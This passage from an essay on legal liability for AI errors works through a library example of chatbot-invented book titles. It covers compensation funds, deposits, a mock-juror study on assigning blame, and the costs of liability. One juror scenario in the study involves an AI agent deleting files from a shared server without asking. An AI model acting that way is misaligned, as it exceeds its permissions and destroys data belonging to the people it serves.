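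Tax revenue reaches libraries only if the law directs it there. California made a similar rule for tobacco in 2016, when it raised taxes and directed part of the money to prevention lessons in schools. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) proposes compensation funds paid for at least partly by the AI industry and modelled on the schemes that protect customers when financial firms fail. The funds would pay claims that are too uncertain, complex or expensive to take to court. The paper mainly addresses harm nobody could foresee, which hardly describes invented books, but a $15 claim would certainly qualify as too expensive to litigate.

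Reviewing each $15 claim would still cost too much. A fund could instead give every library a grant based on the number of questions it answers. Libraries would not have to prove anything, and librarians would still have a reason to stop searching at a sensible point because longer searches would not increase the grant. Some libraries would receive more than they had lost and others less.

### Fees and deposits

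A library could also protect itself by taking a $15 deposit for each search and refunding it if the book turned out to exist. The library wouldn't need to go to court or know anything about the model. Curl's lead developer considered something similar for security reports.

For a library, the deposit would probably cost more than it saved. If taking and refunding each payment cost $1 in staff time and card fees, 1,000 requests would cost $1,000, more than three times what librarians lose to invented titles. The deposit would also discourage poor patrons and people who half remember a real book. An archive would have a conflict of interest, because it would keep the money whenever it failed to find a document.

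Deposits make more sense when each false request is expensive and a large share of requests are false, as with security reports to curl in 2025. If an invented report costs a project $200 of volunteers' time and one report in five is invented, the expected cost is $40 per report, so it is worth spending a dollar or two to handle a deposit. Even then, a skilled researcher with no money to spare might not report a real flaw.

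### How mock jurors divide the blame

Any rule based on fault depends on how people assign fault. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in an online experiment in which 199 people in the United States acted as jurors. Each judged two of four invented cases. In the first, criminals used AI to clone a voice and fake a kidnapping. In the second, someone passed an AI-written weight-loss plan to a friend with kidney problems. In the third, a confidential manuscript leaked through an AI system. In the fourth, an AI agent deleted files from a shared server without asking.

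The participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI system itself. Of the 190 whose answers to both cases passed an attention check, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then told everyone that an AI is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

Three participants who had begun with the same division show what could happen to the AI's 15%:

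| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second answer, participant A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second answer, participant B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second answer, participant C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Participant A moved all of the AI's share to the deployer. In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%), at least some of the AI's share went to the victim or the user. This includes people like B, who scaled up the other three shares in proportion. Only 27% of answers raised the victim's or user's share by more than scaling would, as C's did. The lower figure better measures how often people singled out the victim or user for more blame, because using the higher one means assuming that the deployer should answer for everything the AI did.

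In the last stage, participants learned how their percentages would affect the payments. Some learned, for example, that victims with half the fault or more would receive nothing. A few answers then crossed a threshold, including one that cut the victim's share of the fault from 50% to 49%. This happened in 10 of 258 answers from people who had learned a rule with a threshold, and in 3 of 131 from the comparison group. None of the four rules had a clear effect by itself, but together they raised the share of answers on the victim's side of the threshold by an estimated 3.9 percentage points.

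Nguyen and colleagues conclude that careless deployers and users should be jointly and severally liable, so the victim could collect full compensation from either. Suppose a court holds a penniless user 60% responsible for a library's $15 search and the deployer 40%. If each owed only its own share, the library would collect $6, but under joint liability it could collect all $15 from the deployer. The proposal would not help when jurors shift the blame to the victim, as they did in 23 of the 97 answers.

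The researchers think jurors would be unlikely to invent fault to make a company pay. Their results are encouraging, but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Unlike real jurors, the participants also did not discuss the cases with one another. Most of the victims in the cases had done something careless, such as ignoring advice to back up their files. Jurors might place much less blame on a librarian who only answered a patron's question.

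### What developer liability could cost

Chatbots also help people outside the conversation. A patron who arrives with the right title and author saves the librarian time. In the library example, 980 of the 1,000 requests are for real books. If the chatbot saved the librarian five minutes on one in ten of them, it would save $245, offsetting most of the $300 the invented titles cost.

A developer that had to pay for the harm its chatbot did to outsiders, but earned nothing from the good it did them, might offer fewer answers than would be best for everyone. This weakens the case for strict liability and for taxes on each answer, since both discourage use of the chatbot in general. The case for the lookup remains as strong, because the lookup removes most of the invented titles and keeps the real ones. Negligence therefore looks better when a chatbot's answers do outsiders a lot of good. Erdélyi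 and Erdélyi also think liability law should take account of AI's social benefits, and they worry that too much strict liability would hold back innovation.

Small businesses could lose out too. Manic (2026), in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says About You*, predicts that liability will make answer engines cautious and that they will stop naming businesses whose identity is ambiguous. This is commentary without data, but the incentive is real. Suppose that recommending a small pizzeria earns the developer 1 cent an answer and the pizzeria 20 cents, while occasional errors cost the pizzeria an average of 2 cents an answer. The pizzeria still gains 18 cents. But a developer that had to pay for every error would lose an average of 1 cent an answer, so it might recommend only large chains with well-known names and menus.

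A negligence rule reduces this danger, because a developer that takes reasonable care can name the pizzeria without having to pay for the remaining errors. A duty to correct after notice is risky because the easiest way to comply would be to stop mentioning the business that complained. A restaurant that wanted its prices corrected could disappear from the answers altogether, so the duty would have to require a correction where one is possible.

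### Agents that contact people by themselves

An AI agent can find a reference and ask a library for the book before any user has read the request. In the library example, users took only one title in ten to a librarian. If agents requested all 10,000 titles, libraries would receive 200 requests for invented books and lose $3,000 instead of $300. The 9,800 requests for real books would probably be a much bigger burden, but confabulation wouldn't be the cause.

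The developer's lookup would now save $2,700 for the same $20, and more expensive precautions would also become worthwhile. The 20 invented titles that still got through would cost libraries $300, or 3 cents a message, so a second check that cost a cent a message and caught most of them would pay for itself. When users chose which titles to pursue, the remaining cost was only 0.3 cents a message, so the same check would have cost more than it saved.

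Asking users to approve each message would not be a good substitute. If each approval took a minute, users would spend $5,000 worth of time to save $3,000, and many would soon approve everything without reading it. Their approval could still shift the blame to them. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, warn that the person who approves an agent's action may be exposed to liability while its designer is not. They also warn that any party in the chain that faces no liability will invest too little in prevention.

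Responsibility for an agent's message should often be easier to trace than responsibility for an invented title that a patron brings in on a slip of paper, because the deployer can record what the user asked for and what the agent did. *Acting with AI* (2026) would base liability on how the human and the AI divided the planning, where courts can reconstruct this, but accepts that strict liability compensates victims better where the evidence is unavailable. This suggests a rule for agents that would make a deployer liable for the full loss if it could not produce the records, giving it a strong reason to keep them.

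Deposits might also work better with agents than with people. An agent could attach a $15 deposit to its request, and the library could refund it when it found the book, both automatically. If one title in 50 were invented, the deployer would lose an average of 30 cents a message, which is more than enough to make the lookup worthwhile. The library could still answer people for free, but it would need a way to tell them apart from agents, and an email an agent sends from its user's address looks much like one the user wrote.
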